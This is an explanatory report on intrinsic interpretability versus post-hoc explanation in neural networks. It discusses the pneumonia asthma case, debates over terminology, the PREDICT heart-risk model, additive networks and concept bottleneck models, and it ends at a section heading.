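# Interpretability and explainability in neural networks: models understandable by design and explanations after the fact

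## The two ideas and the words used for them

A neural network is a computer program that learns to make predictions from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Such networks often predict well, but the people who build and use them usually cannot tell how a network arrived at a particular answer. Researchers have two ways of dealing with this. They can design the model so that people can understand the parts that compute its output, which is called *intrinsic interpretability*. Or they can train the model without that restriction and then use a separate method to produce an account of what it did, which is called a *post-hoc explanation*.

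### The pneumonia study

A group of institutions studied whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, as roughly one in ten did. With a reliable estimate, a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, described the study, which Caruana had worked on.

The group compared several kinds of model. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about the patient by one number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A rule-based system learned if-then statements from the records. The lecture slides *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) also list a method that predicts from the most similar past patients. The group also tested neural networks, which performed best. Such comparisons usually use the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen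 patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one dataset the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on another the gap was only about 0.02.

Someone then read the rules and found one that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a *lower* risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the records did contain this pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that learned from those records would score asthmatics as low-risk, and a hospital that relied on the scores would send home patients whom intensive care had been saving. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because the test patients had received the same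 care and the asthma rule would therefore have made the model's predictions more accurate.

The group chose logistic regression over the neural networks, although nobody had seen the asthma rule in a network. It inferred that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, the more accurate networks must have learned it too. Caruana and colleagues report no measurement that would confirm this. The inference is plausible, but the decision did not depend on it. The group could have fixed the asthma problem by retraining the network without asthmatics, deleting the asthma entry from the data, or relabeling the asthmatics as if they had died. But it could not find out what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, in which case a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death. Logistic regression had also learned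 the asthma pattern, but there the fault was in a single number, which anyone could change from negative to positive or set to zero.

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a model in which a person can inspect every term as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar patterns that the original study had not recognised. In the model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. The researchers suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. This supports the original group's worry that the data held other misleading patterns besides asthma. That group also had readable models in the 1990s but seems to have missed both patterns, which suggests that people find faults in a readable model only if they look for them.

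### Weights, activations and black boxes

Why could the group read one model and not the other? A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, either from the data or from the layer before it, and computes

*a* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*).

The *w*'s are the unit's *weights*, *b* is a constant, and *g* is a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result *a* is the unit's *activation*, which the unit passes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and constants in small steps until the network's predictions on the examples come close to the known answers. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

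Logistic regression is, in effect, a single such unit. It has one weight for asthma, and the sign of that weight shows whether asthma raises or lowers the prediction. In a network with several layers, the asthma entry feeds many units in the first layer, and each combines it with the patient's other data before passing the result on. Asthma may then lower the predicted risk for one patient and raise it for another. Someone who has the network's file can read every weight, but no single weight sets the effect of asthma, so there isn't one number they could correct.

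People call such a model a *black box*, a phrase with two senses that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A model can be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner can keep it secret. Deep networks, which have many layers, tend to be black boxes in the first sense. Rudin's example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts were using in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person would be arrested again. Experts had designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggested to Rudin that people could understand the model if the company published it.

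The two kinds of black box need different remedies. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, publishing it would be enough to make it understandable. Publishing the weights of a large network lets outsiders inspect every number but leaves most of its behavior unexplained. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares such a network to a pseudo-random number generator, whose code anyone can read but whose output nobody can predict in practice. People who study a secret model face a different problem, since they may not know which variables it uses and may not be allowed to query it. Rudin adds that owners who want to keep a model secret have a reason to make it complicated, because outsiders could easily reconstruct one with only a few terms. Many commercial language models are both too complicated for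 the public to understand and secret, while their own developers face only the complexity.

### Two questions, and a quarrel over words

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) divides the field by two questions. The first is how a model works. Lipton calls this transparency and applies it to the whole model, its separate parts and the procedure that trained it. The second is what information a model can provide besides its prediction. For example, a program that classifies a tumour as malignant might also display the past tumours it treats as most similar. A doctor can use those to check the diagnosis, though they reveal little about the computation behind it. Lipton points out that human explanations mostly answer the second question. We justify our decisions in words, but the process that produces the justification may be different from the one that produced the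 decision.

Lipton uses "interpretability" for both ideas, while Rudin separates them. She calls a model interpretable if its form obeys constraints that make it understandable or useful to someone in its field of application. She uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model to account for a black box, which she thinks is a poor substitute for an interpretable model when the stakes are high. Her two terms therefore express much of her argument and are not neutral labels.

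Other researchers distinguish the two words differently or not at all. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from thirteen works, and these definitions are hard to reconcile. Miller (2019) equated the two words. Berente and colleagues treated interpretability as dependent on the person trying to understand, and explainability as a property of the algorithm. For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, whereas an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and its users' goals.

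Gambhir and colleagues use the two words in nearly the opposite way from Broniatowski. In their review, interpretability concerns whether one can understand, or at least approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. Explainability is a second step, which connects those findings to existing knowledge of the subject. On the pneumonia data, a researcher would interpret the model by noticing that asthma lowers the score, and explain it by tracing that effect to intensive care. A model can be interpretable even when no one can explain it. For example, astronomers understand every parameter in the formulas they use to describe how density varies within the dark matter haloes around galaxies, but they cannot say why it varies that way.

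This contradicts Rudin's usage. Her "explainable" models are black boxes with an explanation added, so her standard case is a model that is explainable but not interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues hold that in general no such model exists, because one must interpret some part of a model before one can relate it to anything. The two sides disagree because they define the words differently, not because either is wrong about neural networks. Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions match common usage among AI researchers. The table that Zschech and colleagues compiled gives that claim little support, though in one entry Molnar also treats explainability as the more demanding of the two.

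Because "interpretability" and "explainability" alone don't show which idea is meant, this report uses longer terms from here on. A model has *intrinsic interpretability*, or interpretability by design, if it is built so that people can understand the parts that compute its output. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output or behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The report uses *black box* in both of Rudin's senses and specifies which one where the difference matters. It uses "explainability" on its own only when describing how other people use the word.

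### When understanding comes, and what it is about

The contrast between design and explanation combines two distinctions that are better kept separate. The first concerns timing. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc methods by whether understanding is secured before or after the model is fixed. The second concerns what a person examines, which may be only the model's inputs and outputs, or the weights and activations in between.

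Understanding by design often concerns a model's insides, and understanding after the fact often concerns its outputs. For example, the additive model of the pneumonia data is designed so that its insides are understandable. A *surrogate model* is a simple model that someone fits to imitate a black box's outputs, after the black box has been trained and without examining its insides.

Much of the work on trained networks examines their internals. Gambhir and colleagues describe the probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, physicists who have trained a network to classify the sprays of particles from collisions can test whether it registers a spray's mass by training a probe to recover the mass from one of the inner layers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer, though the network may not use it. More ambitious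 research aims to reverse-engineer a trained network piece by piece. All of this work is post-hoc in that it happens after training, but it aims to answer Lipton's first question, how the model works. Lipton himself warned in 2016 that his division was not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques are meant to establish what a model's parameters do.

In the remaining combination, designers build in a guarantee about outputs from the start. Rudin mentions models whose designers force the output to increase whenever a certain variable increases. A designer could constrain a pneumonia network so that, all else equal, its predicted risk never falls as age rises. Doctors would then know this one fact about its behaviour but understand its inner workings no better than before.

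Distinguishing timing from object matters in the argument over which approach to prefer, because an objection to imitating a network's outputs may not apply to studying its activations, even though both are post-hoc. Secrecy also limits the choice of object, since an outsider who can only send queries to a company's model can study only its outputs, however good the methods for looking inside become.

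### Faithfulness and plausibility

A good explanation of a model may be faithful, plausible, or both. *Faithfulness* is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing a person finds it, whether or not it is faithful.

A faithful explanation must match a model's predictions and also correctly describe how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, but not race. Both variables are correlated with race in the data she had worked with, so a second model that does use race could reproduce the first one's predictions fairly well. Used as an explanation, the second model would imply that the first uses the fact that a person is black to predict their arrest. This might accurately forecast the first model's output, but it is a false description of the computation, which doesn't use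 race.

In the extreme case, two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have the same value in every record. A model that computes *f* = *x*₁ and an explanation of it as *f* = *x*₂ will then agree on all the data, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. To tell them apart, one has to change *x*₁ while holding *x*₂ fixed and observe the output. A deliberate change like this, to an input or to a part of the model, is called an *intervention*.

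An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and another explains them. Its builders trained the second model to produce the explanations that human players had given. This training rewards sounding like a human player but doesn't check whether the explanations match how the first model chose its moves. More broadly, Lipton worries that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people will end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are misleading but persuasive. He compares them to admissions officers who cite an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" to cover for racial or gender discrimination.

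The asthma rule, by contrast, faithfully described what the rule-based system would compute, but it was absurd to anyone with medical knowledge, and that absurdity revealed the fault. If the group had instead asked for an explanation of the neural network that doctors would find convincing, it would probably have got one about age and fever that didn't mention asthma.

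## What makes a model's structure understandable

The pneumonia researchers could correct their logistic regression because a single number set the effect of asthma. This is one of three ways of understanding a model that Lipton distinguishes, and a model can be understandable in one way but not the others. For example, a person may work out a prediction by hand without knowing what the model's numbers represent. Even someone who knows what every number represents may be unable to understand the model as a whole.

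### Three kinds of transparency

A model is *simulatable* if a person can use the input and the weights to work through every calculation that produces the prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. In a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, one branching point might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

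*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, not the finished model. Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, and its training can be proven to find a single best set of weights, as long as no input duplicates or combines others. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep networks had no comparable proof, and that nobody understood why their training worked so well.

A linear regression with five clearly named inputs has all three properties. With 5,000 inputs, each weight still has a meaning and the proof about training still holds, but working out a prediction by hand takes 5,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, that is almost 14 hours. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since five inputs and 5,000 are only three orders of magnitude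 apart.

A very deep decision tree is harder to classify. If it has twenty yes-or-no questions in a row, a person can follow one patient through it in a minute or two, but the full tree can have 2²⁰ end points (over a million), too many for anyone to survey. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. A patient who contests a decision may need only the single path, but a hospital looking for another rule like the asthma one has to search the whole tree.

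A small neural network with four inputs, two layers of sixteen units and one output has 336 weights, not counting the constants, so a person working at the same pace could calculate a prediction in about an hour. The network is easier to simulate than the large regression, but it isn't decomposable, because a unit in the middle combines everything in the layer before it into a quantity that nobody has a word for.

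A linear model whose five inputs are labelled only *v*₁ to *v*₅ also fails on decomposability, though anyone could calculate its predictions. Lipton points out a similar problem in practice: linear models often match the accuracy of deep networks only after people have heavily reworked the inputs, whereas the networks take raw or nearly raw data. Choosing between the two can then mean giving up either algorithmic transparency or understandable inputs.

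Even when an input is clearly named, its weight can mislead, because the weight's meaning depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate flu vaccination with more flu or less, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it leaves them out, vaccination can act as a proxy for them, because vulnerable people are more likely to get the vaccine.

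### Whether any class of models is understandable as such

Lipton concludes from cases like these that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A model of any of these types can be so large that a compact neural network would be more transparent. Anyone who calls a model interpretable should therefore say which kind of transparency they mean and show that the model has it.

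The argument holds for simulatability, which depends on size, and for decomposability, which depends on the inputs, but not for algorithmic transparency. The proof about training covers linear regressions of every size, and Lipton accepts that linear models do better than deep networks in this respect.

Rudin agrees that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, but she still defines it by constraints on a model's form, which vary from field to field. The constraint may be that effects add up, that the model respects a law of physics, or that it reasons from similar past cases. For data in tables, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning that the model uses few terms, because people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. Sparsity doesn't help in other fields.

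This answers much of Lipton's objection, since a regression with 5,000 terms does not count as interpretable just because it is a regression. But it also makes the term "interpretable" broader. Rudin describes a spectrum from models whose variables people can understand jointly to models with a single light constraint. A large network whose predicted risk never falls as age rises would be on that spectrum, although nobody could work through its calculations or say what each part represents.

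Gambhir and colleagues also place interpretability mainly in a model's form rather than the values of its trained weights. Sparsity is a problem for this view. Suppose two regressions both have 5,000 terms, but training sets all except five of the weights to zero in one of them. They have the same form, but only the sparse one is small enough to understand. Gambhir and colleagues also count access and documentation towards interpretability, so a model that nobody outside a company can access is uninterpretable to outsiders, however simple it is.

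If understanding depends on the person, a definition of interpretability should include that person. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that compares two methods of reaching an answer. A person can let the model compute its output and translate the result into words, or translate the input into words and reason to an answer without the model. If both methods give the same answer for every input, the model is interpretable to that person. Under this definition, any function is interpretable in principle, given the right person and translation, and a model can be partly interpretable if the two methods agree only on some inputs.

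Nobody could check this by trying every input, because even a picture of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or roughly 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues wrongly say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰.) People have to examine the model's parts instead, and four recent works describe what they should find there.

### An explanation for every part and every combination

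Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) complain in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that people still call models explainable because they "know it when they see it", which is no use to an auditor. They propose dividing a diagram of the model's calculations into pieces and attaching an *annotation* to each one. An annotation is a claim about what the piece does, together with evidence that the claim is true. The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the piece and observing what changes, provided that the intended audience accepts it.

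An explanation has *structural coverage* when every piece of the model has a valid annotation. It also needs *compositional coverage*, meaning annotations that describe how the pieces combine. For example, if one piece computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure, a reader still needs to know whether the model adds or multiplies the two.

The regression *y* = 2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 1 is easy to understand because each unit of *x*₁ adds 2, each unit of *x*₂ adds 3, and the model adds these contributions to a constant of 1. With 10,000 inputs, each part is just as easy to describe, but saying that 10,000 contributions add up tells a reader only that the model is linear. Merry and colleagues think such a model could still be understandable if its inputs fall into meaningful groups, such as laboratory values and medications, that someone can explain one at a time. Automatically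 generated inputs may not fall into such groups.

Merry and colleagues are more lenient with decision trees. They annotate each path and then explain how the paths combine by saying that exactly one applies to any input. This is still true of a tree with a million end points, but it is as uninformative as the statement about 10,000 contributions, so by their own reasoning a very deep tree should fail too.

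Merry and colleagues use the network with 336 weights to show why dense networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, fail the criterion. The stronger part of their argument is that nothing in the wiring suggests which groups of connections do a job that a person could name. In a sparse network, where a unit might feed only three of the next sixteen, the wiring at least suggests where to divide the network. The number of possible subsets of connections, 2³³⁶ or about 10¹⁰¹, proves little by itself, because a regression with 10,000 inputs has far more subsets and is easy to divide up. Merry and colleagues also stress that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a network that fails it might still be explainable.

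### The PREDICT heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues tried their criterion on PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. Its builders derived it from the records of 401,752 patients. It takes 12 facts about a patient and adds up their contributions, plus three terms for facts that modify each other's effects, into a score *η*. The predicted risk is then

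risk = 1 − *S*₀^exp(*η*),

where *S*₀ is the chance that a person with a score of zero gets through five years without such an event. For women *S*₀ is 0.9832. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, with the reference value for everything else, therefore has a risk of about 1.7 percent. Current smoking multiplies exp(*η*) by 1.86, a factor known as a hazard ratio, and raises her risk to about 3.1 percent.

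The explanation consists of 12 annotations for the individual facts, four for groups of them (demographics, biological measurements, smoking and illnesses, and medications) and one for the whole. The groups are not fully separate, because each of the three extra terms combines facts from different groups. For example, age is in the demographic group but also changes the effect of diabetes, and Merry and colleagues count that interaction under diabetes. The groups add up exactly this way, but someone who reads only the demographic group misses part of age's effect.

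A generative AI tool drafted the annotations, and Merry and colleagues checked them by hand, but at least two mistakes remained. One annotation gives former smokers a 15 to 25 percent higher risk than people who never smoked, but the hazard ratios listed as evidence, 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, mean 9 and 8 percent. Another puts the hazard ratio for diabetes at about 2.0 at age 40, but the coefficients beside it give about 2.5 for a woman of that age, calculated as exp(0.544 + 0.0223 × 16.1).

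The mistakes are in the explanation, not in PREDICT, and anyone with the coefficients can correct them. The criterion requires only that a valid explanation exists, so PREDICT probably still passes. But the model has just 12 inputs, and authors who knew it well failed to catch every error. Checking each claim about a large network would be much harder.

### Five conditions for particular statements about a model

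Nobody could annotate every part of a language model with billions of weights. At the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set a narrower goal for their own model, Steerling-8B. They want certain kinds of statement about the model to be reliable. One kind divides the score of a possible next word among *concepts*, units of meaning that a person recognises, such as "sports", and a remainder that belongs to no concept. A model is inherently interpretable with respect to such statements if its training procedure ensures five conditions:

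1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the statement take part in computing the output.
2. *Agreement*: the statement correctly predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output will change if someone alters those variables.
3. *Validity*: the alterations are of a kind that training prepared the model for.
4. *Interpretation*: the description attached to each variable is accurate.
5. *Coverage*: the described variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the statement reports the remainder.

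Suppose a word's score is 10, with 6 coming from "sports", 2 from "money" and 2 from the remainder, so coverage is 80 percent. Setting the "sports" contribution to zero should lower the score to about 4. If the score falls only to 7, agreement fails. Validity matters because a network that wasn't trained on blanks may process them abnormally, in which case blanking out a word is weak evidence of what the word did. Even when all the numbers are right, interpretation fails if the "sports" variable also carries information about gender, a problem called concept leakage.

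None of the five conditions limits the number of parts. A regression with 10,000 well-named inputs could meet them all and still be too big to grasp. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) does include a limit. It requires that the model and its user agree on what each concept means, that fixing the concepts fixes the output, and that the model combines concepts only in ways the user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" may be well defined, but it violates the last requirement.

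### The path that computes the output

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng et al., 2026) defines a method as intrinsic if its understandable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them directly changes the output. A probe does not qualify, because deleting it leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

The test has two weaknesses. First, it depends on which components count as understandable, because every weight that affects an ordinary black box's output also lies on the path to that output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted definition or measure of understandability. Researchers often measure sparsity instead, but a unit in a sparse network may still respond to several unrelated things. Second, the test doesn't distinguish parts designed to be understandable from parts found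 to be understandable later. If someone finds an understandable part in a finished network and shows that altering it changes the output, that part is on the path too, yet the survey classes such work as post-hoc.

### Where the criteria disagree

Some networks send part of their information through named concepts and the rest through an unlabelled side channel. Gao and colleagues count these networks as intrinsic designs that give up some transparency for better performance. Madsen and colleagues would accept such a network if the concepts carried enough of the prediction and the statement covered the rest. Merry and colleagues treat the side channel like any other part of the network, so they consider the explanation incomplete without an annotation for it.

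Merry and colleagues would also disagree with Madsen and colleagues about the calculations that lead up to the concepts. The concept layer of Steerling-8B holds about 4 percent of the model's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expressly do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Merry and colleagues would require annotations for the other 96 percent as well. Their definition doesn't depend on how a model came about, so an ordinary network could meet it if someone managed to explain all of it after training. Madsen and colleagues' definition would exclude that network unless its training procedure ensured the five conditions.

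The stricter criterion suits someone looking for unknown faults, since another fault like the asthma rule may be in the part of the model that nobody has described. The five conditions are enough for someone who wants to know whether one named concept influenced one answer.

### Understandable and still wrong

A model can meet any of these criteria and still be wrong about the world. Merry and colleagues acknowledge this, since they require evidence only that a claim is true of the model. In PREDICT, taking drugs for high blood pressure raises the predicted risk, with a hazard ratio of 1.40 for women and 1.34 for men at average blood pressure. The ratio shrinks as blood pressure rises, but by the published coefficients, a woman on the drugs has a higher predicted risk than an otherwise identical woman off them until their systolic pressure reaches about 208.

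The drugs' coefficient correctly describes how PREDICT computes its score, and it may help the model predict well. But the drugs don't cause the extra risk. Doctors prescribe them to people who are already in danger, and a patient who thought the coefficient measured the drugs' effect might stop taking them. The coefficient doesn't show why the risk is higher, and Merry and colleagues could add the warning to their annotation only because they knew why doctors prescribe the drugs.

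## Image and tabular networks built to be understandable

PREDICT was easy to annotate because its score is mostly a plain sum, with one coefficient for each fact about the patient. But a single coefficient can't describe a risk that stays flat for years and then climbs, and coefficients for individual pixels don't help explain a photograph, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Researchers have therefore designed neural networks that learn flexible relationships but still let people inspect part of the computation. Depending on the design, that part is a set of curves, a layer of named concepts, a collection of stored image patches, or a map of what each pixel contributed.

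### Additive networks

An additive network contains a separate small network for every input and adds up their outputs. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, write it as

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ),

where E[*y*] is the predicted average or probability, *β* is a constant, and each *f* is a small neural network that receives only one input. For a yes-or-no outcome, *g* converts the probability into log-odds, as in logistic regression. If every *f* were a straight line, the model would be logistic regression. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia patients also added up curves, but it fitted them with decision trees.

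Training adjusts all the small networks together. Each *f* has one input and one output, so a person can understand it by plotting it as a curve, without knowing what the units inside it do. The curves describe the computation exactly. To reproduce a prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds the heights to *β* and converts the total into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues shift every curve to average zero over the training data, so a height above zero raises the prediction.

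Ordinary units tend to produce smooth curves, but real data sometimes contain sharp jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues also tried a unit that computes *f*(*e*ʷ(*x* − *b*)), where even a moderate *w* gives a very steep slope. On intensive-care records, the new units produced much jumpier curves than the ordinary ones but about the same accuracy. A doctor could therefore see quite different curves depending on which unit was used, even though test accuracy gives little basis for choosing between them.

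Agarwal and colleagues compared additive networks with linear or logistic regression and with unconstrained networks on four datasets:

| Task | Regression | Additive network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care (score, higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| Financial fraud (score, higher is better) | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.728 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
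| Credit scores (error, lower is better) | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 |

The additive network is almost as accurate as the unconstrained network on the first two tasks, but its error is 14 percent higher on house prices and 5 percent higher on credit scores. House prices are hard to predict with a sum because the effect of location depends on longitude and latitude together. San Francisco and Redding, a much smaller city about 300 kilometres to the north, have almost the same longitude, so the model has to add the same amount for longitude to both. It can use the latitude curve to lower its predictions for Redding, but this lowers them by the same amount everywhere else at that latitude.

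An effect that depends on a combination of inputs is called an *interaction*, and leaving one out of a model can mislead readers even when it barely reduces accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues trained an additive network to predict reoffending from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016. The curve for race gave Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. They then trained a version with separate outputs for men and women. Its curves gave Black women a lower risk than Black men, but gave white and Hispanic women a higher risk than men of the same group. The original curve had resembled the men's because men made up 81 percent of the data, so it was misleading about women even though it described the first model exactly. The second model was only slightly more accurate for women, with a score of 0.723 compared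 with 0.716, a difference smaller than the score's variation between test runs.

The usual fix is to add terms for pairs of inputs, which a person can view as heat maps. The pneumonia data have 46 facts about each patient and therefore 1,035 possible pairs, so somebody has to choose which to include. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) describes a model that gives each input and each pair its own small network, uses penalties to limit the number of terms, and can force a curve to rise or fall throughout. The paper reports that this model predicted better than the alternatives in most comparisons on synthetic and real insurance data. Pairs may therefore be enough for many tables of this kind, though they cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

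Correlated inputs cause a problem that extra terms don't solve. If two inputs always have the same value, one can add any function *h* to the first curve and subtract it from the second without changing a single prediction:

[*f*₁(*x*) + *h*(*x*)] + [*f*₂(*x*) − *h*(*x*)] = *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x*).

An input may seem to raise risk in one trained copy of the network and lower it in another. Agarwal and colleagues partly address this by training many copies and drawing all their curves on one graph, so that readers can see where the copies disagree.

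The same ambiguity weakens a correction they recommend for racial bias, which is to keep race in the model during training and then set its curve to zero. They recommend this because if race is missing from the start, its effect tends to spread to correlated inputs. The correction is probably better than leaving race out, but nothing in the training forces the whole effect onto the race curve, and some of it may remain in other curves, such as the one for previous arrests.

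### Concept bottlenecks

A curve for the brightness of one pixel would tell a radiologist nothing, so an image network needs some other part that people can read. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network in two:

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The network *g* turns the image *x* into a short list of concept values, and *f* predicts the label *ŷ* from those values alone. This layer of named concepts is called a *concept bottleneck*. Koh and colleagues tried it on 36,369 knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 from ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also tried it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as black wings. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new images.

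There are three ways to train such a model. In *independent* training, *f* learns from the true concept labels while *g* learns separately to predict them. In *sequential* training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its predictions. In *joint* training, both learn at once to minimise

(error on the label) + *λ* × (error on the concepts),

where *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. With *λ* close to zero, this is an ordinary network.

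A user can correct a concept that the model gets wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a bird with black wings, but *g* gives "black wing" a raw score of −1 and "brown wing" a raw score of +1, which correspond to probabilities of 27 and 73 percent. (These scores and the weights below are invented, but Koh and colleagues used the same procedure.) Two species, one black-winged and one brown-winged, match the bird equally well in every other respect. For the black-winged species, *f* multiplies the two scores by 0.5 and −0.5, for a total of −1. For the brown-winged species, it multiplies them by −0.5 and 0.5, for a total of +1. Between the two, the model therefore gives the brown-winged species a probability of 88 percent.

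A birdwatcher who can see the wings, but may not know the species, now marks them as black. The program sets "black wing" to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images, say 3, and "brown wing" to the 5th percentile of its own, say −3. The totals become +3 for the black-winged species and −3 for the brown-winged one, so the model gives the right species a probability of 99.8 percent.

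On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of attributes before accuracy improved much. In both experiments the corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the results are for a user who never makes a mistake. As with the blood-pressure drugs in PREDICT, a concept that helps the prediction may not be a cause. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting "swelling" could make the predicted grade more accurate even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

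Before any corrections, the jointly trained model misidentified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for an unconstrained network. Independent and sequential training did worse, at 24.0 and 24.3 percent. On the knees, joint and sequential training both did better than the unconstrained network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441, and sequential training needed only about a quarter of the data to match that network. The difference between the two tasks makes sense, since radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade, while the 112 bird attributes may leave out something that distinguishes two similar birds.

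### Concepts that carry more than their labels

A correction is meaningful only if the number called "black wing" represents black wings and nothing else. Joint training rewards the network for encoding other information in that number too. Suppose *g* gives 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every blackbird. Both values round to "yes", which is correct, but *f* can use the second decimal to distinguish the species. This problem, called concept leakage, is invisible to a user who reads "black wing: yes", and a user who sets both values to 1 deletes information that *f* needs.

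When Koh and colleagues lowered *λ* to 0.01 on the knee x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the final grades slightly less accurate. They concluded that the predicted concept values had not lined up well with the true concepts. This is a likely symptom of leakage, though badly learned concepts might have the same effect.

The bird results are suspicious too. Joint training had a species error 4.4 percentage points lower than sequential training, but almost the same concept error, 3.1 percent against 3.4. Slightly better concepts may explain part of the gain, but the rest probably came from extra information in the exact concept values. Koh and colleagues had chosen the *λ* that gave the highest species accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and a leaking model can easily meet both criteria. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the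 same settings for both datasets and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them.

The concepts can carry extra information even without joint training, because the birds are labelled by species rather than by photograph. If most crows in the data have black wings, Koh and colleagues mark every crow as black-winged, even in photographs where the wings are out of view. To label such a photograph correctly, *g* has to predict the wing colour from the head, the beak or perhaps the background, in effect by recognising the species. A variable trained this way is named after a body part but partly detects species.

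The simplest fix is to give the concepts more weight in training, but on the bird data that seems to reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also tried feeding *f* the concept probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, instead of the unbounded raw scores. Corrections then worked better, but the species error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent. They suspect that this version is harder to train. The probabilities may also carry less extra information.

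A side channel can carry the extra information instead. Gao and colleagues credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022) with designs in which the label is *y* = *f*(*c*, *z*), where *c* stands for the concepts and *z* for the unlabelled values. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that the side channel may also carry the listed concepts. If a radiologist deletes a false bone spur from *c*, *z* may still contain it, and the prediction may hardly change.

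Developers therefore add penalties to keep the two routes apart. One technique trains a second network to recover the concepts from *z* and penalises the model whenever that network succeeds. Another pushes the side channel's vectors to be at right angles to the concept vectors. This is a weak guarantee, because a side-channel vector can be at right angles to the concept vectors and still be active for exactly those x-rays that show bone spurs. Madsen and colleagues reported in 2026 that, as training compute grew, the separation in their language models became cleaner and more of the prediction ran through the named concepts. These are a developer's measurements of its own models, and they may not carry over to an image network with ten or a hundred concepts.

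Another variant, which Gao and colleagues call concept embedding models, represents each concept by a vector, which captures nuances that a single number loses. But a longer vector also has more room for information that the concept's label doesn't mention, so the original problem is harder to rule out.

### Prototype networks

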